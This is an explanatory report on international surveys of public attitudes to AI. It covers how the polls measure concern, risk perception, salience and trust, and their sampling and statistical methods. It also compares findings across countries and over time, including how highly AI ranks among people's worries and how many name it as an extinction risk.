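# What Drives Public Concern About Advanced AI: Evidence from Surveys Across Countries

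## What the surveys measure and how they are run

Polling firms, universities and charities survey samples of adults about how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), what they expect from it and whom they trust to control it. Regular polling on AI across many countries is recent. Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and 37 a year later, as reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Gallup, the American polling company, is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026.

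Politicians, companies and campaigners cite survey results when they argue over rules for AI. Much of that argument concerns advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond today's frontier, including possible systems that match or exceed humans at most tasks. Whether the polls support the claims people base on them depends on what the pollsters asked and whom they asked.

### Four attitudes that polls often run together

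Concern is a negative feeling about AI, such as worry, nervousness or fear. Pew measures it by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The question compares the two feelings, so someone who is very concerned and very excited gives the same answer as someone who feels a little of each.

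Gallup ran into this problem when it tested its own questions. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, many participants refused to choose. A woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others were calm about their own prospects but worried about other people's. Gallup replaced the either/or question with separate yes/no questions on whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. A respondent can therefore count as both happy and worried, so the share who say yes to "worried" does not measure the same thing as Pew's share who are more concerned than excited.

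Risk perception is a judgement about how likely or how serious a harm is. In its 2026 survey, for example, Pew asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. People could also answer that they were not sure. A retired person may expect heavy job losses without worrying about them, and a nervous person may worry about AI without having a particular harm in mind.

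Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing their country, without offering a list. Someone who tells Pew that AI worries them may name the cost of living when Gallup asks, and not think of AI.

Surveys on AI measure two kinds of trust, and the difference matters for policy. The first is confidence that AI gives accurate or safe results. A joint study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG measures this by asking people how willing they are to trust AI systems. The second is confidence in a government or company to manage AI. Pew, for example, asks people how much they trust their own country, the European Union, the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. A person can rely on a chatbot every day and still doubt that their government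 can supervise the company that makes it.

Some questions fall outside all four. For example, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* covers whether people think their country's existing laws on AI are sufficient. That is an opinion about policy, and it does not necessarily follow from worry, expected harm or distrust.

### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Nearly all cross-national polls ask just about "AI", or about AI in daily life. Gallup's test interviews give some idea of how people understand the term. Asked what AI meant to them, participants mostly talked about chatbots and left out things like search tools, smart home devices and business software that makes predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean all AI. Gallup also tried defining AI abstractly, as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but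 this confused people more than it helped. Its final definition lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, answering questions) and names specific tools, with examples that vary by country.

This was a sensible choice for a questionnaire that has to work in 140 countries, but it ties the answers to products that already exist. Safety policy for advanced AI deals instead with tests that a developer must pass before releasing a powerful model, limits on training the next one, and plans for systems that people might fail to control. A respondent who reports worry may be thinking of fake videos or a daughter's job prospects, so researchers can't assume that person supports limits on training runs without asking. Likewise, people who report no worry may be comfortable with a tool that drafts letters but have no view on a system that outperforms scientists.

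A few pollsters ask about more powerful systems. Public First, a British research and polling company, included questions on losing control of advanced AI in the international poll that GZERO Media (2026) covered in June. One difficulty with such questions is that many respondents will be considering the issue for the first time.

Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't. The percentages therefore depend on whether they are based on aware adults or all adults. If half the adults in a country have heard of AI and 60% of those say it worries them, the worried are 60% of aware adults but 30% of all adults, and either figure could be reported. People who have heard of AI but don't use it are still asked these questions. Lau and Nugroho report that many such people gave reasoned answers in the test interviews, but that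 Gallup will monitor this group's comprehension during fieldwork before drawing firm conclusions. That caution seems appropriate for a test of 48 interviews in four countries.

### Whom the pollsters reach

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Pollsters who interview face-to-face usually draw districts at random, then households within those districts, then one adult per household. Telephone pollsters can have a computer dial random numbers. No comparable list of e-mail addresses exists, so organisations that want a probability sample online recruit offline. They draw home addresses at random, invite the residents to join a standing panel, and send each new survey to some of the members. Pew Research Center now recruits members of its American Trends Panel this way and notes that the method gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection.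 Panel members answer online or by telephone with a live interviewer.

An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The survey company selects respondents from the pool until it has filled its quotas, which are target numbers for groups such as women under 35 or residents of a given region. The finished sample matches the country on those traits but may not match it on others. If people who like technology are more likely to join panels, for example, quotas for age and sex will not correct the imbalance. Some companies also use river sampling, which recruits people through links and advertisements while they are doing something else online. Ipsos (2026) used its own panels, partners' panels and river sampling to question roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025.

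A polling company may use more than one method, so its name alone does not show how a survey was run. Ipsos also runs KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel of Americans recruited by address. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI, used it in October 2026 to survey 2,015 US adults about AI. Ipsos screens respondents even on this panel. The survey's list of AI services contained an invented one, and Ipsos removes anyone who selects it before delivering the data.

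The interview method also affects who responds and what they say. Web surveys miss people without internet access, a large group in some middle-income countries. In its 2025 global survey, Pew interviewed people face-to-face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. It used the telephone in countries such as the United Kingdom and a mixed-mode probability panel in Australia. An interviewer can repeat a question the respondent didn't understand, but respondents may also give a live interviewer a more respectable answer than they would give on a screen. These differences in method, like flaws in opt-in panels and translations, can be mistaken for differences of opinion between countries.

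After fieldwork, pollsters correct the sample by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily than others. If a sample is 40% women in a country that is 50% women, each woman's answer gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each man's a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men are worried, the raw figure is 48% and the weighted figure is 50%. Weighting corrects imbalances that the pollster can measure and has census figures for. It assumes that the women who answered resemble the women who did not.

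In February 2026, Pew sent a survey on AI to 5,854 members of its American panel, and 5,119 (87%) responded. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) also reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel. This is one of the more careful surveys in the field, and a low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong, but the people who answered could differ substantially from those who did not.

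### The margin of error

The margin of error expresses how far a sample's result may lie from the population's through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a survey of 1,000 people gives a result of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges computed this way would contain the true share. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. For a subgroup of 250, such as adults under 30, the margin doubles to about 6 points.

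Comparisons are less precise than single figures because both figures contain error. The margin of error is about 4.4 points for the difference between two countries with 1,000 respondents each, or between two yearly waves of that size in one country. Many news stories about rising or falling worry are based on smaller changes.

Weighting widens the margin of error. For Pew's survey of 5,119 Americans, the formula for a simple random sample gives 1.4 points, but Pew publishes 1.6, the margin for a simple random sample of about 3,750. The formula also assumes random selection, so it isn't justified for opt-in panels. For its online polls, Ipsos instead publishes a "credibility interval", which comes from a statistical model and is about 3.5 points for 1,000 people. Neither measure includes errors from badly worded questions, poor translation or people who never answered.

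### Medians and averages across countries

Pew summarizes its 37-country survey with medians. For each answer, it ranks the countries by the share of respondents who chose it and reports the share in the middle country, the nineteenth. The median describes a typical country in the set rather than a typical person, since Sweden counts for as much as India.

Suppose five countries have 1,400, 330, 85, 50 and 10 million adults, of whom 20%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% respectively are worried. The median is 55%, and the average weighted by population is 28%, because most of the adults live in the country where only 20% are worried. Both figures are correct, but the median does not mean that most people in the world are worried. Ipsos uses a plain average, in which each country counts equally.

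Pew takes a separate median for each answer option, so the medians need not add up to 100%. For the jobs question, the four medians in TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) add up to 93%. All of these summaries also depend on which countries are included. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Monitor's list has changed over time, and Pew's list grew by half in a year, so the overall figure may shift because the set of countries changed, even if opinion within each country did not.

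### The main programmes

Seven programmes supply much of the cross-national evidence. A dash stands for a detail left open.

| Programme | Wave | Countries | Sample size | Interview mode | Funder | Core question on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Global Attitudes Survey | Spring 2026 | 37 | 44,657 in another report from the same survey | Telephone, face-to-face and online | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? |
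| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Online, mostly opt-in panels | Ipsos | Do products and services that use AI make you nervous? |
| Gallup World Poll with Microsoft | 2026 | More than 140 | About 1,000 in most countries | Mostly telephone or face-to-face | Gallup and Microsoft | Does AI make you feel worried, happy, sad? (yes/no for each) |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll | 2021 | 121 | About 125,000 | Telephone and face-to-face | Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? |
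| International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) | 2024 module on digital societies | About 30 in a typical module | At least 1,000 per country as a rule | Face-to-face, post or web, by country | Each national member pays for its own survey | Views on digital technology, including AI |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 2024–25 | 47 | About 48,000 | Online panels | KPMG and the university | How willing are you to trust AI systems? |
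| Public First | 2026 | At least 9 | — | — | — | Will AI make society better or worse? |

Pew's total comes from *Worldwide both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked*, a Baptist News Global story on a different Pew report from the same round of interviews, so the count for the AI questions may differ somewhat. Gallup published its first AI results from this project in September 2026, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) covers 37 countries. Pew's September report also covers 37 countries, but it comes from a separate survey with different questions. The ISSP, unlike the others, is a collaboration of academic institutes that agree on a common set of questions each year and add it to their own national surveys.

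Several of the funders have a commercial interest in AI. Microsoft and Google sell AI products, KPMG advises companies on adopting them, and Ipsos sells research to firms that do both. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, and the large polling companies have reputations to protect. Sponsors are more likely to influence the choice of topics. A company that wants to know how customers feel about AI in shopping or medicine will pay for questions about those uses, and few such companies have needed to know what people in Jakarta or Lagos think about systems more capable than any now on sale.

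## What repeated polls show across rich and poorer countries

Pew, Ipsos and Gallup all published new cross-national results on AI in 2026, and at first the findings seem to conflict. Pew found more concern than excitement in most of the countries it surveyed, while Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in nearly all of the countries it surveyed. The pollsters agree much more about where people worry most, which is in Western countries, nearly all of them rich.

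### Concern in Pew's surveys of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%), and lowest in South Korea (16%), India (19%) and Israel (21%). Equal concern and excitement was the most common answer in 15 countries, and no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any country.

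In the survey behind Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), Italy had the same figure as the US, and Greece, in fifth place, was only three points lower. The margin of error for comparing about 5,000 Americans with 1,000 people in another country is roughly 3.4 points, so the order of the top five could easily be due to chance.

A year later Pew asked the question in 37 countries. TechSpot reports medians of 37% mainly concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited. The share mainly concerned is three points higher than in 2025, but the later survey covered more countries, so results within individual countries are a better guide to change. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the Pew report by the Russian news agency АПН, gives the share mainly concerned as 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada.

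The rise was four points in Australia and Brazil and two in the United States, and each change is small enough to come from sampling error. All three countries were also at the top of the 2026 list, and countries at the top of any list tend to include some whose samples happened to run high. Pew describes the change modestly, and the subtitle of Lippert's report refers to growing concern "in some places".

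The table shows Pew's figures for the two years side by side, along with the answers on jobs and inequality discussed next. All numbers are percentages of adults, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Income class | Mainly concerned, 2025 | Mainly concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Expect a wider rich–poor gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | High | 49 | 53 | 76 | 52 |
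| United States | High | 50 | 52 | 71 | 46 |
| Canada | High | — | 50 | 61 | 41 |
| Greece | High | 47 | — | 68 | 42 |
| South Korea | High | 16 | under 21 | 76 | 54 |
| Israel | High | 21 | under 29 | — | — |
| Brazil | Middle | 48 | 52 | — | — |
| India | Middle | 19 | — | — | — |
| Nigeria | Middle | — | under 25 | 26 | — |
| Median of all countries | | 34 | 37 | 46 | — |

The entries marked "under" come from АПН's list of countries where mainly excited people outnumber mainly concerned ones: Israel (29% mainly excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). TechSpot names only Israel, most likely because it counted only clear leads and the two groups are nearly the same size in the other four countries. Bangladesh is on the list although only 10% of people there are mainly excited. If fewer than 10% are mainly concerned, more than 80% either have mixed feelings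 or gave no answer.

### Jobs and the gap between rich and poor

Pew got far more lopsided answers when it asked about AI's consequences than when it asked how people feel about it. A median of 46% think AI will lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, while 9% expect more, 13% expect little difference and 25% are not sure. By TechSpot's count, people who expect fewer jobs outnumber those who expect more in 34 of the 37 countries. The share expecting fewer jobs is highest in South Korea and Australia (76% each), followed by the United States (71%). Majorities in Greece (68%), Canada and the United Kingdom (61% each) and France (60%) also expect fewer jobs.

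Nigeria is the only country where more people expect AI to add jobs than to cut them, and the gap, 27% to 26%, is within sampling error. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than either.

Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that pessimism about jobs is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. Part of that gap comes from differences in how many people have an opinion. Within many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect losses, and TechSpot attributes much of this to the number of poorer and less-educated people who say they don't know. A country with many undecided people can have a low share expecting job losses even if hardly anyone there expects gains.

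A rough check is to compare only the people who expect fewer jobs or more jobs. In the United States, 71% expected fewer and 5% expected more, so 93% of those who expect a change expect a loss. The same calculation gives 84% for the 37-country medians and 49% for Nigeria. The 84% is only approximate because the medians come from different countries. The difference between rich and poorer countries gets smaller but remains, with Nigerians who expect a change more hopeful than Americans who do.

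Pew found that in all 37 countries, more people think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor than think it will narrow it. South Koreans are again the most pessimistic, with 54% expecting a wider gap, followed by Australians at 52%. In most countries, no more than one person in ten expects AI to narrow the gap. The share is largest in Pakistan, at 24%.

South Korea's results show why it matters to distinguish feelings about AI from perceptions of its risks. Koreans are among the people most likely to predict that AI will cause job losses and growing inequality, but among the least likely to call themselves mainly concerned about it. South Korea resembles Australia in its predictions about jobs and inequality, but India in its level of concern.

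### Ipsos and Gallup on mixed and positive feelings

For its AI Monitor, Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make people nervous. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, the two feelings are almost equally common, and many people report both. Respondents in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while those in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Overall, 54% say AI products have already changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expect a greater effect in the next three to five.

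Gallup's results look the most positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults have positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 countries, most adults who have heard of AI think it will improve their daily lives, but most expect a positive effect on the country as a whole in only 18. This difference fits Gallup's test interviews, in which people were often less worried about themselves than about everyone else. Diego-Rosell adds that worry is high in Western countries.

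Pew's and Gallup's figures can both be right, even for the same population. In a country that matched Pew's 2025 medians, 34% would be mainly concerned about AI, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. If Gallup asked these people separately about positive and negative feelings, the 42% would report one of each and cancel out. If the 16% then reported only positive feelings and the 34% only negative ones, negative feelings would lead by 18 points. But people who are mainly concerned may well feel hopeful too. If 18 of the 34 points, a little over half, also reported a positive feeling, the two sides would be level. With any more than that, Gallup would find more positive than negative feelings, although Pew found more concern than excitement. Ipsos's finding that many people feel both makes this quite plausible. The two polls also cover different sets of countries, and Gallup leaves out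 people who have never heard of AI. Experiments on how far question wording alone can move answers are covered later.

For now, neither poll is good evidence that the world as a whole fears or welcomes AI. Large numbers of people in most countries do both, and the two pollsters classify them differently.

### The jump of 2023 and the plateau since

Only in the United States has Pew asked its concern question every year since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) carries the series up to June 2026:

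| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern rose by 14 points. It has moved by no more than two points in any year since. Over the same period that concern rose, the group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the mainly excited group fell from 15% to 10%.

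Ipsos found the same pattern across countries, with attitudes moving suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 waves and shifting little since. The firm attributes the change to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. Two organisations using different questions, samples and countries found a jump in the same year, so a flaw in one survey is unlikely to explain it. The timing fits ChatGPT well, though these polls can't separate the effect of the product from that of the surge in news coverage that came with it, much of it about dangers.

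Ipsos also notes that opinion is changing more slowly than the technology. Concern jumped once and then stopped rising, whereas it should have climbed year after year if it followed what AI can do. It looks more like people formed an impression in early 2023 and kept it.

Overall concern could look steady in Pew's polls even if people were becoming more worried, because an American who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Pew's jobs question gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while overall concern barely changed. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, and the shares who expected little difference or weren't sure both fell.

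Young adults account for much of that growth. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected job losses rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. It rose eight points among people in their thirties and forties, three among those aged 50 to 64 and five among those 65 and over. A 12-point change is too large to attribute to sampling error, even if each survey had included only 250 people under 30. АПН reports a similar pattern for concern in other countries. Older people are still more likely to be concerned, but the recent growth comes from the young, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Studies of individuals are needed to test whether age itself drives concern.

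Outside the United States, Pew has no earlier data on the jobs question and only two years of data on concern. Ipsos has run five waves, but not always in the same countries. The claim that concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off is therefore well supported for Americans, reasonably well supported for the mostly online populations Ipsos reaches, and untested for most people in Africa and South Asia.

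### Do people in richer countries worry more?

Lippert and colleagues at Pew conclude that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Other pollsters found much the same. Ipsos found nervousness concentrated in Europe and North America, and Gallup found worry concentrated in Western countries. In the Public First poll that GZERO Media covered, Nigeria had the largest net share of people who think AI will be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

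People in richer countries tend to be more concerned, but there are large exceptions. Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans in Pew's surveys, even though Brazil is a middle-income country. South Korea and Israel are high-income countries with some of the lowest levels of concern Pew has measured. In Pew's 2025 ranking, Brazil was near the top with Italy and Australia, and India was near the bottom with South Korea and Israel.

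Brazil is also odd because its results differ between polls. Pew's respondents there are mostly uneasy about AI, while Public First's are among the most optimistic in its poll, and Ipsos places Latin America as a whole on the excited side. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since Pew asks about feelings and Public First asks about the effect on society. The samples may also contribute, because Pew interviewed Brazilians face-to-face in 2025, which brings in people without internet access. Any one of these polls is therefore an unsafe basis for a claim about Brazilian opinion on AI.

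Region describes the exceptions better than income does. If the worried countries are "Western" ones, as Gallup puts it, then South Korea is no longer an exception, because a rich Asian country can be grouped with poorer ones. Even before ChatGPT existed, Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed saw AI as a good thing for society. But region doesn't fit every case, since Brazil differs from the rest of Latin America in Pew's data. Region is also only a label, so it doesn't explain why Koreans and Australians, who make the same gloomy forecast about jobs, feel so differently about AI. A later section covers researchers' attempts to explain such gaps with statistical models of many countries.

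Awareness of AI rises with national income much more reliably than concern does. In 2025 Pew found a strong correlation between a country's GDP per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. About half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Concern may therefore be low in India partly because some people there have not yet thought about the subject.

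### The opposite pattern in 2021

The largest survey had quite different results. Gallup interviewed 125,000 people in 121 countries for the 2021 World Risk Poll, and 39% said AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years. Another 28% said it would mostly harm them, and the rest gave neither answer. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, optimism was most common in the regions that lead the technology's development. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected mostly help and 13% mostly harm. The foundation found the most distrust in low-income regions, naming Southern Asia and most of Africa. In Tanzania 62% expected mostly harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda, and no more than a quarter in any of the three expected mostly help.

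The foundation's claim that "clear majorities" expected harm across all these regions is hard to reconcile with its own global figure of 28%. Southern Asia and Africa hold roughly two-fifths of the world's adults. If just over half of them expected harm, they would account for about 20 of the 28 percentage points, and only about 13% of people in the rest of the world could also expect harm. Europe and the Americas would then have to be as unconcerned as Eastern Asia. The foundation probably meant that more people expected harm than help. The East African figures are specific and don't have this problem.

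Even with that correction, the 2021 pattern is nearly the reverse of the recent one. In 2021 the pessimists were in Africa and Southern Asia. But in Pew's 2026 survey, at least as many people in Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh are excited as worried, and in 2025 only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned.

The foundation cited South Korea and Japan as examples of optimistic countries in 2021, and South Koreans still show very little concern in Pew's surveys. So some of the reversal comes from a shift in attention from the rich East Asian countries that stood out in 2021 to the Western ones that stand out now. What remains to be explained is mostly the apparent change in opinion in Africa and Southern Asia.

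### What could explain the reversal

Opinion may really have changed. In the American series, concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and a similar rise in other Western countries would move them well up any ranking. But that would explain only half of the reversal. People in Kenya or India would also have to have become more positive over the same years, perhaps because they now have free chatbots on their phones. This is believable, but no pollster has shown it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's account of attitudes to AI relies on the 2021 wave, and the poll can't measure change since ChatGPT without a later wave that asks the same question in the same countries.

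The two polls cover very different sets of countries. The World Risk Poll covered 121, including some of the poorest, such as Uganda, while Pew's 37 are all high-income or middle-income. If distrust in 2021 was deepest in countries that Pew doesn't survey, the two polls' results for "poorer countries" are for different groups of countries. Coverage can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because Kenya was in both polls. In the World Risk Poll, 57% of Kenyans expected mostly harm, but in Pew's 2025 survey Kenya was not among the five countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned.

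The Kenyan results are also hard to compare because the two polls asked about different things. The World Risk Poll asked people to predict whether AI would do more harm than good to their country, while Pew asked how they felt about AI and offered a middle answer, which a median of 42% chose. A Kenyan could expect harm and still find AI exciting, just as South Koreans expect it to destroy jobs without calling themselves mainly concerned.

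Pew's jobs question is closer to the World Risk Poll's, because both ask for a forecast about the country over 20 years. People in richer countries are now more pessimistic on that question too, so the wording of the concern question can't explain all of the reversal. However, jobs are only one of the things people might consider when asked about help and harm.

The last explanation, which may well be the most important for the poorest countries, is that some people had never heard of AI. Many of those interviewed in East Africa in 2021 probably knew little about it. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. Schooling does not fully explain this gap, because among people with primary education or less, 43% of those online expected AI to mostly help, compared with 34% of the whole group. People asked to judge an unfamiliar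 technology from abroad may give a cautious answer, and in 2021 the foundation counted such answers in its figures for the whole population.

Internet access also affects the Ipsos results. If half of a country's adults were online and answered as the world's internet users did in 2021, a web survey would find 44% expecting AI to help, while a survey of the whole country would find 36%. Online polls make poorer countries look more hopeful than they are, but make little difference where nearly everyone is connected. Pew's face-to-face interviews in India and Nigeria avoid this bias, and people there still report little concern, so web panels alone don't explain the pattern in the recent polls.

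Gallup is in the best position to settle the matter because it did the interviews for the World Risk Poll, and its 2026 questions include one on AI's effect on the respondent's country. But Gallup now skips people who have never heard of AI, so its new percentages must be converted to shares of all adults before they can be compared with those from 2021. Otherwise, Kenyans could seem to have become far more hopeful than they have.

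## How high AI ranks among people's worries, and how many fear extinction or loss of control

The polls so far show how many people worry about AI, but not how that worry compares with their other concerns. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI. That same month, when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1 in 200 gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology". That is the category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks answers to the question over time.

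### Why widespread worry can leave AI far down the list

People who tell Pew they are concerned about AI can be just as concerned about food prices, schools and the war in the Middle East. Gallup's respondents have to choose among problems. In September 2026 they gave about 1.3 answers each, so a problem that someone ranks third usually goes unrecorded. The government and poor leadership led with 30%, followed by the cost of living (13%), the economy in general (11%) and immigration (10%). Technology got 1%, and no more than that in any month from January onwards (Gallup, 2026).

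Gallup's question is also about the present, whereas much of the worry about AI is about the future. Someone who thinks AI will wreck the job market in 15 years can still say that the biggest problem today is the price of groceries. Worry about climate change is also largely about the future, and climate change also got only 1% in September.

Many Americans also seem to expect job losses from AI to fall mostly on other people. Although 71% of Americans expect AI to cut jobs within 20 years, Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that only 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Saad's covers only workers and has no 20-year horizon.

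### Lists, rankings and unprompted answers

Pollsters have three main ways to measure how much an issue worries people, and the results can differ by a factor of four. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) gave people a list of issues, and 88% chose the cost of living and 78% the National Health Service (NHS). In the same month, Ipsos asked Britons to name the important issues without a list, and 23% mentioned inflation or prices and 19% the NHS (Ipsos, *Issues Index June 2026*, 2026). Many people probably stop after the first issue or two that come to mind, while a list reminds them of the rest.

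The percentages from a list also depend on how long it is and how many items people may choose. If each person picks four of 12 concerns, the average concern gets 33%, but 33% would be very high if each person could pick only one. A list also can't measure concern about anything the pollster left off.

Ranking forces people to make trade-offs. In December 2025, the American polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,011 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 15, then the second biggest from the rest (*December 2025 Omnibus Topline*, 2025). The firm shuffled the list because people tend to favour options near the top. Ordering all 15 issues would be tiresome, so some researchers use MaxDiff instead. Respondents see several short sets of issues and pick the most and least important in each, and a statistical model turns those choices into a score for every issue.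 *The UK's biggest challenges*, by Brufatto and Edwicker, used this method in a September 2025 YouGov poll of 4,368 British adults. One weakness of ranking is that everyone has a top issue, even people who don't care much about any of them.

Open-ended questions don't suggest answers to people, but someone has to sort the responses into categories. Neither Gallup nor Ipsos has a category for AI alone. Ipsos uses "AI / Technology", and Gallup's wording is broader still, so complaints about other technology can inflate both figures. Coders could also easily file "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment, which would lower the AI figures. In the United States, such misfiling could make only a small difference. Unemployment got between 1% and 3% in every month from March to September 2026, so even if all of those answers had been about AI, the AI total would not have passed about 4%.

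### How AI ranks on each measure

The highest ranking comes from Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. The poll covered eight advanced economies, including Japan, Poland and Singapore, and seven emerging ones, including Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.

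GZERO Media doesn't report how many concerns people were offered or how many they could choose, so the order of the concerns is more informative than the "third". It also gives no country-by-country figures for this question, and instead compares countries on whether people think AI will make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans, which matches the pattern in Pew's surveys. People in those countries may also rank AI higher among their concerns, but not necessarily, since an Indian who expects great things from AI could still count its development among the big questions of the next five years.

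AI ranks much lower when people name issues unprompted. In January 2026, Ipsos telephoned 1,004 British adults and asked for the most important issue facing the country, then for other important ones. Under 0.5% named AI and technology as the main issue, and 2% mentioned them in answer to either question, according to Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026). Immigration reached 41% and the economy 34%, while local government and council tax were mentioned as often as AI. Little had changed by August, when five of 995 people named AI or technology as the main issue, according to the tables in Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026). The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, far below a third. In the latest wave, in November, inflation and immigration tied for first place, according to Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain*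 (2026).

British opinion of AI worsened over this period, but AI still barely registered as a national issue. According to the ONS, the share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. So about one in ten Britons stopped being neutral, and almost all of them became negative.

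Gallup also asked people in 107 countries an open question about their country's main problem. It interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country between March and October 2025 (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026). The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (Gallup, *The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026).

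Public First's poll suggests that AI is a latent issue, one that many people will call important once someone raises it and that could move up quickly if events kept it in the news. The poll does not show that AI has overtaken immigration as a political issue. In Britain, one of its 15 countries, 39% of people named immigration without prompting in Ipsos' June 2026 poll, and AI did not make the top ten, where the lowest entry stood at 10%. Public First also asked about the next five years rather than today, and its figure pools very different countries.

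In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey published in May, senior congressional aides chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The aides were guessing at voters' priorities, but their guesses matter because they advise lawmakers.

### How many people name AI as a cause of extinction

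None of these measures shows what people fear from AI. A few researchers have looked for the most extreme fear, that AI could wipe out humanity, by asking people to list likely causes of human extinction and counting how many mention AI unprompted.

In the largest of these studies, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents listed the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. An OpenAI language model sorted the answers into about 20 categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "robots" counted as AI, while "technology" on its own went into a separate category. The researchers then weighted the results to match the British population on age, education,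 vote in the 2024 election and other traits.

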